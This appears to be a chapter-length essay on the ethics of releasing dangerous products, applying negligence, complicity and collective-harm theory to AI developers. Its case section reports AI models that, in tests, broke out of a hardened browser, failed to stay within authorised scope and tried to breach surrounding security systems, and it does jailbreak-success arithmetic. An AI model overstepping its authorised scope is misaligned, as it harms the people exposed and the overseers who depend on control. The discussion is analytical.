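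Many people find this kind of comparison repellent. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically compared risks with costs, which is more or less what the Hand formula requires. Viscusi partly blames hindsight, because jurors see one dead person and an $11 repair, not the cost of repairing every car. A better reason for the reaction is that the court found Ford had weighed other people's lives against its own profits, whereas Hand's formula gives the victim's loss the same weight as the firm's.

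As with the $100 million safeguard discussed earlier, the formula gets much harder to use when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose that delaying an AI model would cost $2 billion and remove the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The formula permits release if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 5,000, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of delay. At 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is $1 billion, so the release passes, but at 1 in 1,000 it is $10 billion and the release fails.

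Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe that precisely. A developer has no record of past catastrophes to estimate it from, as car makers do with fires. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the chance was below 1 in 5,000, you would need to see about 15,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe. The burden of delay is uncertain too. It should include what other people lose by waiting, such as patients who would have benefited from the model, while some of the revenue that the firm loses goes to its rivals. If delay only halves the risk, the threshold becomes 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 5,000.

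A manager who cannot decide between the two probabilities can still use the formula by averaging them. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the higher figure is right, the expected loss is $2.8 billion and she should delay. But very pessimistic estimates then dominate the result. A 1 percent chance that the true probability is 1 in 10 adds $10 billion to the expected loss by itself. So before using the formula, the managers must decide on other grounds which estimates to take seriously.

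### Risks that a firm may not impose

Under the Hand formula, gains to many people can outweigh a terrible loss to one. T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, called contractualism, we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and we compare people's objections one at a time. He imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, while many people watch a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once means interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's disappointment compares with the technician's pain.

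The technician's pain is certain, whereas a product release usually gives each person only a small chance of being hurt. Contractualists disagree about how strongly such a person can object. "Ex ante" contractualists discount the objection by the probability of harm, while "ex post" contractualists consider the objection of whoever ends up hurt.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). He imagines choosing a vaccine for a million children who will otherwise die. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The second vaccine will probably let about 1,000 children die, but beforehand each child has good reason to prefer it, so Frick thinks we can justify it to all of them.

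This reasoning is less comforting when applied to a catastrophe. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill 8 million of the world's 8 billion people at random. Each person's risk of death is one in a million. People accept risks of that size for minor conveniences, so nobody seems to have a strong objection to the release, even though the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

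The ex post approach gives serious weight to the eventual victims, but it may forbid too much. We know that driving will kill somebody, and that person's death matters far more than anyone else's convenience, so the approach seems to require banning cars. Strangely, it can also be more permissive about the epidemic than about cars, because the epidemic will probably have no victims.

In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that each of us has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to our own advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from road transport. By this standard, an AI developer would have to show that people who never use its model also get something in return for the risk.

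One advantage of Hansson's test over the Hand formula is that you can sometimes see that a system is unfair without knowing the exact probability of harm. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what belongs to the system. If a developer can include every future medical discovery, almost any release will seem to work to everyone's advantage.

### Three decisions in 2026

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. It was the first model the company had placed at that level of its Preparedness Framework, its own rules on dangerous capabilities. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the details. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections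 and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and began a restricted rollout two days after announcing the rating. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities at first, with wider access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

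On the contract view, this was a fairly good release, because OpenAI told customers about the restrictions and the likely interruptions. Telling customers does not protect a hospital whose computers an attacker breaks into. Giving defenders early access does help such bystanders, and brings the release closer to Hansson's idea of a risk that benefits the people exposed to it. A hospital that is slow to install security updates would benefit much less.

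Due care is harder to assess. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, there would be about a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including software that detects misuse and a team that responds to new jailbreaks. The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not publish the probability of such harm or an estimate of its cost, so outsiders cannot check that judgment with the Hand formula. It also did not offer in the announcement to pay for any attacks that got through, as the social-costs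 view would require.

OpenAI decided differently about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the company had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The earlier Astra had done well on tests of that kind. In one set of trials it never tried to break into surrounding security systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried in 56 percent. OpenAI therefore seems willing to release a very capable model only if it stays within its authorised scope. On the reported evidence, due care supported shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though a press account gives outsiders little idea of how badly the model failed.

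In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' tested abilities, risks and safeguards. On weapons, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could substantially increase what they can do. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. If both statements are right, the case for releasing the model depends heavily on whether its safeguards work and stay in place.

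### What these documents prove about knowledge

Grimshaw's lawyers had to reconstruct what Ford knew from test results, internal reports and a former executive's testimony. AI developers now publish much of this information themselves, with dates. OpenAI's post *Strengthening cyber resilience* said the company was planning as though each new model could be highly capable in cybersecurity. Later, on 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the critical level, and by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that it did. After an attack, OpenAI would struggle to claim that it had never considered the danger.

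Knowing that a model could do harm is different from knowing that it probably will. Ford argued in *Grimshaw* that if awareness of a "possible" injury was enough, jurors could condemn almost any design, because a safer alternative nearly always exists. The court agreed that the proper test was conscious disregard of the probability of injury, but found that the word "possible" had not misled the jury. A system card can show that a firm knew about a dangerous ability, but someone accusing the firm of recklessness would still have to show that it knew its safeguards left a substantial and unjustified risk.

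System cards can also help a firm's defence by showing that it tested its model and acted on the results. A firm looks worse if it discourages staff from describing dangers plainly. According to Viscusi, General Motors gave its staff a list of words to avoid in reports on possible faults, including "defect", "dangerous" and "safety", and he suspects this was partly out of fear of lawsuits. Engineers who follow such instructions may still know about the danger, but their managers will find it easier to say that nobody told them.

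A firm knew at least what it published in a model's system card, and it may have known more. Two Ford engineers told Copp privately that they were worried about the Pinto's fuel system and that management would not pay to change the design. An AI developer's staff may have similar doubts that never reach a system card, and their messages could matter more than the card in a lawsuit. Unpublished internal tests are also evidence of what a firm knew. If OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra unchanged after the reported tests, and the model then did damage by exceeding its authority, the company could not say that it had failed to notice the problem.

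## What makes a supplier complicit in a customer's wrongdoing?

Nobody intended Ford's Pintos to catch fire, but a customer who uses a product to poison someone chooses to cause harm. That customer usually deserves most of the blame, but people disagree about how much the supplier deserves. The law does not settle this. Capps (2024) quotes the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, who found "no consensus" on what should make someone guilty as an accomplice.

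### How a free choice gets in the way

Sanford Kadish, a criminal-law scholar at Berkeley, examined this question in a 1985 article, "Complicity, Cause and Blame". People are normally responsible for harm they cause. If you leave a bonfire burning in a dry field and it spreads to a neighbour's barn, you caused the damage. But suppose you sell a man matches and he decides to burn the barn down. Lawyers have traditionally treated a free and informed decision like his as a cause of what follows, but not as the effect of anything earlier. On this view, your sale didn't cause the fire, so if you are guilty at all, your guilt needs some other basis.

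Blomberg illustrates how far this idea can go with an example using characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, expecting that Omar will probably take revenge. Omar could resist the urge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable.

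In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), Kadish explained that under the law of complicity, a helper becomes answerable for another person's crime by helping intentionally, because he then makes the crime partly his own. Kadish also asked why reckless help isn't enough, given that recklessly causing a death is a crime.

One reason is that the helper's guilt should match the crime. Kadish imagined a bedridden employee who gives a known burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers. The employee realises that the burglar may come back for the cash. If the burglar does, the employee has taken a bad risk but never intended to take part in a burglary. Another reason is that ordinary business would become insecure if people had to worry about every crime a customer might commit.

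Kadish thought the law could meet both concerns by punishing reckless helpers only for crimes of recklessness, such as manslaughter, and only when the risk they ran was substantial and unjustified. He concluded that the real obstacle was a deep-rooted belief that only the person who chooses an act is responsible for it.

He was not persuaded. Suppose a driver crosses a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, skids on ice and kills a hitchhiker. The accident also required a rainstorm, a drop in temperature and a hitchhiker standing in the wrong place, but nobody blames the driver less for that. Suppose instead that a father lends his car to a son he knows to be an inept and reckless learner, and the son kills someone. Most people would punish the father less than the son. The reason can't just be that the death depended on a further event, because the hitchhiker's death did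 too.

Kadish did not want legislators to act on this argument, because he thought America already overused its criminal law, but the argument still matters for moral blame. If he is right, someone else's free choice to misuse a company's product excuses the company less than it might expect. Its blame would depend more on how likely the misuse was, how much the company knew about it and whether it had a good reason to run the risk.

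### Does the supplier have to make a difference?

The philosopher John Gardner denied that free choices break the chain of causes. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argued that someone who hires a hitman causes the victim's death through the hitman. The hitman could change his mind, just as the wind could change after someone throws a ball, but neither possibility breaks the chain. On Gardner's account, the client still does not kill the victim, because many words for wrongs, such as "killing" and "torturing", apply only to the person who commits the wrong directly. He held that principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, and that accomplices do so by affecting what principals do.

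A supplier is therefore complicit only if its help contributes to the wrongdoing. Suppose a poisoner buys a bottle of poison but never opens it, because he finds something better at home. At most, the seller has tried to assist a murder. If the poisoner uses the bottle, the seller has contributed to the murder, even if another bottle would have worked just as well. Gardner thought that the availability of another bottle might occasionally help to justify the sale, but that the seller would still have contributed. It is therefore important for an AI developer to find out what the user did with the model's answers. A poisoner who asked a model for a recipe, ignored the reply and followed a library book got no help from the model.

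Christopher Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that someone can be an accomplice without making any difference. In one of his cases, a man hands a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. The first set works, so the spare tools do nothing, but the man still seems to be an accomplice. Kutz's main example is the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after the attacks of September 2001 arguing that laws against torture did not cover certain interrogations. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened anyway, and some may have happened before the lawyers wrote anything, but he still regards the lawyers as tainted by it.

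In his earlier book *Complicity* (2000), Kutz based this kind of responsibility on a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something people do together. Someone who joins in shares responsibility for what the group does, even if her own part did not change the outcome. This account fits lookouts and government lawyers better than shops. A man who sells poison at the usual price need not think of himself as doing his part in a murder, and a company that releases a model to millions of people has not joined in most of their plans. If complicity always required a participatory intention, almost no commercial supplier would be complicit.

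*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) argues against dropping causation because, when we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that her actions and intentions help to explain why it happened. Without that assumption, it is hard to see what holding her responsible would achieve. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, takes a middle position. He thinks ordinary accounts of causation can handle the standard cases but leave some room for a separate idea of complicity.

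Gardner and Kutz disagree less than it first appears, because Kutz still requires help that could have made a difference. Giving a burglar spare tools meets that requirement, but privately praying for his success does not. Their disagreement matters less for products than for lookouts, because in most product cases the customer used what the company supplied. The harder question is what a supplier must know or want to be complicit.

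### Knowing without sharing the aim

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, wrote *On Complicity and Compromise* with the philosopher Robert Goodin. According to a review, the book began when a young soldier asked Lepora, after a medical talk in a poor country at war, whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes, and later wondered whether this made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

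In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) set a low threshold for complicity. A person is responsible for contributing to a wrong if she acts voluntarily and knows, or could and should have known, that she might be contributing and that the act she is helping with is wrong. She does not have to want the wrong to happen, so a seller who knows that his customer is a poisoner is complicit even if he cares only about the money. Someone who commits the wrong together with others, such as a member of a gang of robbers, is more than complicit, because she does the wrong herself.

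How much blame the helper deserves is a separate question. In the book's formula, it depends on four things: how bad the principal wrongdoing is, how responsible she is for her contributing act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. This blame is "pro tanto", meaning a good enough justification can still outweigh it.

Badness here refers to how bad the wrong is, which is separate from how much blame the person who commits it deserves. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam can deserve more blame because only Jim acts under duress.

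*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, turns the formula into algebra:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness factor, CF the contribution factor and SP the shared purpose. RF depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew the act was wrong. If any of these is completely missing, RF is zero and so is the blame, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint deserves no blame. CF covers how essential the help was, how close it came to the final act, whether the helper could reverse it, when she gave it, and how far she made or followed the wrongdoer's plan.

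The second half of the equation can assign complicity to someone who contributed nothing. Suppose a man does nothing to help a robbery but badly wants it to succeed. If his responsibility is 1, his contribution 0 and his shared purpose 10, his complicity score is 10, although the same summary lists people who contributed nothing as not complicit. One could answer that nobody can be responsible for a contribution he never made, so his responsibility should also be 0. But the second half also leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's aims adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, unless the shared-purpose score already allows for the difference.

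A simple fix is RF × BF × CF × (1 + SP), with shared purpose measured from 0 to 1. Wanting the crime to succeed could then double the blame for a contribution, but could not create blame without one. This version also fits the book's verbal formula, which defines blame only as some function of the four factors.

Neither problem affects suppliers who don't share the customer's aim. The table gives illustrative scores for three such suppliers after a customer has murdered one person. It sets the badness of that murder at 100 and scores responsibility and contribution from 0 to 1.

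| Supplier | Badness | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who sells poison to a known poisoner | 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 60 |
| Shop that sells a common chemical to a stranger | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Developer whose own tests showed that its model helps poisoners | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 24 |

The man who sells the poison knows who his customer is and what the customer plans to do. The shop knows only that people occasionally misuse the chemical, and it would score 0 if it had no way of knowing even that. The developer falls between them because it doesn't know the murderer, but its tests have shown uplift, the ability a person gains from the model beyond what other means provide. Someone who thinks that ignorance of the particular user matters more could reduce the developer's responsibility to 0.2, which would lower its score to 8.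 People using the formula have to state which factor they disagree about, though they can't use it to determine the right number.

Lepora and Goodin's account also has no obvious place for precautions. A developer that tests carefully and blocks dangerous requests knows more about the danger than one that never looked, so it might seem more responsible. The account partly avoids this result because it counts what a supplier could and should have known. The careful developer's safeguards may also make its contribution smaller. If a user gets past them anyway, the developer's efforts still seem to reduce its blame, and the four factors don't fully explain why.

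The contribution factor also depends on how the developer released its model. Only a developer that hosts the model can reverse some of its help by closing a user's account while they are still preparing.

### Customers the firm has never met

A poison seller can refuse to sell to a known poisoner, but a developer releases a model before any particular user has formed a plan, so there is not yet a crime for it to be complicit in. On Gardner's view, if nobody misuses the model, the developer never becomes complicit, although the release may have been reckless. As with Feinberg's drunk drivers, two developers can behave equally badly even though only one becomes an accomplice.

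The developer may still be nearly certain that someone will misuse its product. Suppose a firm sells a chemical to 100,000 people, and 1 buyer in 10,000 would use it to poison somebody. Any particular sale is almost certainly harmless. But the firm should expect about ten poisoners among its customers, and if buyers act independently, the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. The firm therefore knows that it is supplying poisoners, even though it doesn't know which customers they are.

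The English legal scholar Glanville Williams thought it absurd to make someone an accomplice because he knew that some unknown person might use his help in a crime. Kadish agreed that awareness of a mere possibility is not enough, but he did not think the helper had to know who the criminal would be. In one of his examples, a police officer leaves a gun unattended in a playground in a high-crime area. Not knowing who would pick it up would be a poor defence. Kadish noted that a New York law against "criminal facilitation" would not cover this case, because it applies only to help given to a person whom the helper believes to be planning a crime.

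Releasing a general-purpose model is less reckless than leaving a gun in a playground, because nearly all its users want it for something harmless. But as with the gun, knowing the type of crime can be enough to make a supplier blameworthy. The type has to be fairly specific. Car makers can be statistically certain that some customers will do harm, and that alone does not make them blameworthy. A developer that has seen its model help testers with a particular kind of poison knows what to block, whom to consult and what to retest before the release.

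This developer probably meets Lepora and Goodin's threshold, because it knows, or should know, that it might be contributing to a wrong. It would become complicit once someone used the model's help to commit the kind of murder its tests had shown to be a risk.

Recklessness does not make a supplier as guilty as a customer who commits murder. Kadish imagined two coaches of a pistol-shooting team. The first sets up target practice too close to a footpath, and a student accidentally shoots a passer-by. The second chooses a safe place, but she knows one student has threatened a man who often walks there, and the student shoots him on purpose. Kadish thought the coaches could be equally to blame if the two risks were equally large and equally unjustified. Others think risking a murder is worse than risking an accident. Kadish replied that even if they are right, the second coach is guilty of risking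 a murder, not of committing one. A developer that recklessly releases a model likewise seems guilty of risking a customer's crime, not of committing it.

### A slight contribution to a catastrophe

Suppose a user spreads a disease that kills a million people. If one murder scores 100 for badness and badness adds up, this attack scores 100 million. Multiplying that by a responsibility of 0.6 and a contribution of 0.001 gives the developer a score of 60,000, a thousand times the score of the man who sold the poison.

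This is a judgment made after the attack. Before the release, the managers would have to multiply the score by the probability of an attack. At 1 in 1,000 it falls to 60, the same as the poison seller's score, and at 1 in a million it falls to 0.06. Nobody knows the probability well enough to choose between these figures. It is also doubtful that blame grows in proportion to the number of deaths. Someone who kills a million people is much worse than someone who kills one, but it is hard to say that he is a million times worse.

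A more basic objection is that trivial help seems to stay trivial however terrible the crime. Kadish gives the example of a person who shows a known arsonist how to fasten a car's seat belt. Even if the arsonist then burned down a city, few people would think the seat-belt lesson worse than selling poison to a murderer. One draft of the *Model Penal Code* would have punished knowing help only if it "substantially facilitates" the crime, and Kadish would apply the same limit to reckless help.

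A contribution can be a small share of the work and still greatly affect the chance of harm. Telling a burglar the combination of a safe takes a few seconds, but it may turn an impossible crime into an easy one. The seat-belt lesson, by contrast, hardly changes the chance of a fire. If a model raises the probability of an attack that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 1,000 expected deaths, even if the attacker does 99 percent of the work.

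The scale of a catastrophe can make it gravely wrong to raise its probability even slightly, but scale doesn't make help gravely wrong if the help makes no real difference to whether the attack happens. Developers therefore have reason to look for the step where would-be attackers usually fail. A model that gets them past that step may contribute a great deal to an attack, unlike one that only tidies up their notes.

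### Would this make every toolmaker complicit?

Williams worried about how a broad rule would affect ordinary life. He mentioned a man who hires out a car that someone then uses for arson, a taxi driver who suspects that his passenger intends some wrongdoing, and a barman who realises that a customer might drive home drunk. The *Model Penal Code*'s commentary adds the example of a telephone company that knows bookmakers use its lines. If all these suppliers are complicit, the makers of laptops, search engines and kitchen knives must be too.

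Kadish replied that these examples sound harmless because the supplier knows only that a customer might do wrong. The barman looks much worse if he knows that the customer is very drunk, has seen her car keys and pours another double. A rule against reckless help would apply to that barman, but not to one who knows only that some customers drive. Kadish would also have considered limiting such a rule to serious crimes. It would not apply to most toolmakers, because only a tiny share of their sales leads to serious crime and the rest do a lot of good.

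Lepora and Goodin can accept that many toolmakers are complicit to a very small degree. On their view, someone who is complicit "has a case to answer", as the review puts it, but sometimes has an excellent answer. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the German war effort while he protected more than a thousand Jews. A knife maker could answer that people need knives. The drawback is that calling a company complicit then tells you very little until you know how much it contributed and whether it had a good reason, while people who use the word as an accusation usually mean more than that.

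Gardner offers a different kind of limit. He thought that other people's wrongs matter as much as our own, but that it makes sense to give more attention to our own because we are usually better placed to prevent them. On this view, the better placed a supplier is to prevent its customers' wrongs, the more attention it owes them. A knife factory can do almost nothing once its knives are in the shops, but a company that hosts an AI model can often see requests and refuse them, so Gardner's limit reduces its responsibility much less.

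AI developers can also restrict harmful uses of their products in a way that most toolmakers can't. A kitchen knife that cuts bread can also cut people, but a developer can train a model to help with chemistry homework and refuse to help with nerve agents, though the refusals will be imperfect and will sometimes hinder legitimate research. If a developer knows about a specific danger and could remove most of it without losing most of the product's value, it can't rely on the defence that its product is a general-purpose tool. That defence is stronger when the dangerous ability is hard to separate from the useful one, as it often is in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws.

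### How the UN and the OECD grade companies

The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, distinguishes direct, beneficial and silent complicity in human rights abuses. A company is directly complicit if it supplies goods or services that it knows someone will use to carry out an abuse. Its complicity is beneficial if it profits from an abuse that it did nothing to assist, for example when police violently clear protesters from the site of its new data centre. Its complicity is silent if it stays quiet or inactive when abuse is systematic or continuing.

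The philosophers would not call all of this complicity. Lepora and Goodin's précis of their book excludes involvement that has no causal effect on the wrong. On that view, the company with the data centre becomes complicit only if its attitude encourages the police to repeat the wrong. Gardner accepted that a multinational profiting from roads built by slaves arguably compounds the original wrong, but he thought calling this complicity could be misleading. Profiting from an abuse or staying silent about it may still be wrong for other reasons.

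The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, focus instead on how a company is connected to the harm. They are not legally binding. The AI cases in this table are illustrations.

| Connection | Illustrative AI case | What the Principles expect |
|---|---|---|
| The company causes the harm | A developer screens its own job applicants with a model that rejects people because of their race | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide or help with a remedy |
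| It contributes to the harm | A developer adapts a model to identify peaceful protesters, knowing that the police will arrest them | Stop or prevent its contribution, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help with a remedy |
| The harm is directly linked to its products through a business relationship | A deployer breaks its contract and uses a model to spy on journalists, despite the developer's reasonable checks | Use its influence over the deployer, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship |

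In the last case, the developer does not have to provide a remedy, though it may choose to help with one. Much therefore depends on what counts as contributing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidelines for multinational companies, addressed this in its 2018 guidance on due diligence. Under that guidance, a contribution has to be substantial, and creating the general conditions in which abuse is possible does not necessarily count. Other factors are whether the company encouraged the harm, whether it could have foreseen it and how much its precautions reduced the risk. Lepora and Goodin's formula, unlike the guidance, does not explicitly include precautions.

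Both systems extend to AI. The UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies and published a taxonomy of human rights risks from generative AI in 2023. That year, the OECD updated its guidelines to cover the development, sale and licensing of technology more explicitly. The updated guidelines do not generally treat an individual consumer as a business relationship, but they say that a company can contribute to harm that consumers cause. A developer may therefore have contributed to harm even if the person who misused its model was a private subscriber.

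A company's responsibility for an abuse can also grow over time. In 2017 the UN Human Rights Office advised that a bank directly linked to an abuse could eventually be contributing to it if the bank knew about the problem and went long enough without taking reasonable steps. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that learns a customer is using its hosted model to track dissidents and keeps renewing the contract. A developer that publishes its model's weights has very little influence over the people who download them, so it would have to do most of what the Principles expect before the release.

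## Is a firm excused if another firm would have released the same thing?

A developer may decide that its model is dangerous and release it anyway because a competitor is about to release something just as dangerous. Like Gardner's poison seller, it may still have contributed to the harm. But it could argue that the release wasn't wrong, because holding back would have saved nobody.

*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) discusses the general form of this defence, the "inefficacy argument". This argument holds that if your act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to avoid the act.

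The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the argument some of its best support in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that somebody else will save the life if you don't. Parfit thinks you should save the arm, because saving the life would leave nobody better off. For moral purposes, he says, we harm people only if they would have been better off had we acted differently. If a rival would have released an equivalent model on the same day, to the same users and with the same safeguards, the developer's release harms nobody in this sense.

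### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the job will otherwise go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever has the best overall consequences, seems to imply that George should accept.

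In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility a person has for his own acts but not for anyone else's. In a companion case, a captain will have twenty captives killed unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses and the captain says that this leaves him no alternative, Williams thinks the captain is lying. Similarly, a company that says a rival's launch left it no choice still decided to launch, even though the rival gave it a reason to.

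Jonathan Glover was less sympathetic to George. In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", he noted that the excuse could cover almost anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer. But he also thought that people who refuse such work only to keep their own hands clean may make others suffer for it. He argued that we can admire their character without agreeing with their decision. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that Glover accepted that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference.

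Glover thought that acts often make more difference than they seem to. George would make weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion if he took the job. If he refused on principle, he could make it slightly less respectable, and could criticise other weapons scientists without looking like a hypocrite. He might also find more useful research to do elsewhere. Glover conceded that these effects could be negligible for an obscure scientist with a family to feed. They are harder to dismiss for a leading AI developer, whose rivals and regulators watch what it does.

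Williams's objection is weaker for a company than for a person. He was defending George's integrity, meaning the connection between what George does and what he cares about most deeply. A company probably doesn't have integrity in that sense, so his argument gives an engineer a better reason to refuse to work on a release than it gives the firm to cancel it.

### When every firm points to another

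Parfit imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made a difference, given what the other did. If only the difference each gunman made counted, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. In 1984 Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

That raises the problem of who belongs to the set, which Parfit defines as the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In another pair of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a deadly poison, and Y kills the man painlessly before the poison takes effect. Both are responsible if Y would have killed him anyway, but X alone is responsible if Y acts only because the man is already dying, and to save someone else.

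A developer that would have launched anyway can't excuse itself by pointing to a rival's launch. It has a better defence if it planned to hold back and changed its plans only after the rival's model was out and nobody could recall it.

Parfit later changed his mind about sets of acts. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that we can explain these cases by looking at each person's act separately, provided we ask what that person had reason to believe. The table applies his reasoning to two developers, with invented figures for expected deaths.

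| | Rival releases | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Developer holds back | 1,000 | 0 |

If the developer is certain that its rival will release, its own choice doesn't affect the number of deaths. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rival will hold back, the developer reduces expected deaths by 50 by holding back. Parfit thought that people in this position should hold back if there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will.

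He was assuming that holding back does no harm. If it delays medical benefits that would save 20 lives, the developer should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 2 percent chance that its rival will too. When holding back does harm, Parfit treats the case as a coordination problem, in which each side needs to know what the other will do.

The excuse can also be circular. Suppose each of two developers would hold back if it expected the other to, but each expects the other to release. Both release, and each can then cite the other's launch as proof that its own restraint would have been pointless. But their predictions came true only because both developers acted on them. If we accept the excuse from both, nobody answers for 1,000 deaths that the two could have prevented.

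A firm that says a rival would have released the same model often has no good grounds for being certain of that, especially if it never asked. This is a better reply to the excuse than asking what would happen if everyone released dangerous models. Glover didn't think that kind of question helped, because a firm can describe what it is doing as "releasing a model that someone else would otherwise release", and if everyone did only that, the outcome would be no worse.

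*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a reply to Parfit, suggests that acts in these cases are wrong because of the intentions of the people who do them. On that view, it could matter whether a developer launched reluctantly or used its rival's plans as a pretext.

### Compared with what?

The debate about open-weight models has produced a more careful version of the excuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps in their method:

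1. Specify the threat, such as a novice making a particular poison.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the model adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Judging a model by its marginal risk is sensible because it avoids counting information already available in libraries against the model. It also requires evidence, which a firm doesn't provide by merely pointing to a rival's plans. But Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. A developer that says its model adds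 little risk may therefore never have measured the added risk.

How large a firm's contribution looks also depends on the baseline. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each raises a novice's chance of making a poison by one percentage point over the best model already available. Each developer can call its contribution small, but together they have raised the chance by ten points.

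Glover invented a case with the same structure. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit took a whole bowl, each would plainly have robbed someone. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Developers could avoid the mistake of counting each small contribution as nothing by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do before any of the ten releases.

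### Competitor clauses

OpenAI wrote a version of this reasoning into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Its stated reason was that such a release could raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. To lower its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had released such a system, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

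The clause is narrower than the ordinary excuse because OpenAI can't invoke it based on a prediction alone. Two developers with such clauses could not both lower their safeguards just because each expected the other to. But one careless developer could still start a decline in standards. If several companies need only be more careful than the least careful one, its standards partly determine theirs. Glover called this kind of process a spiral and compared it to a run on a currency, in which each sale makes further sales more likely.

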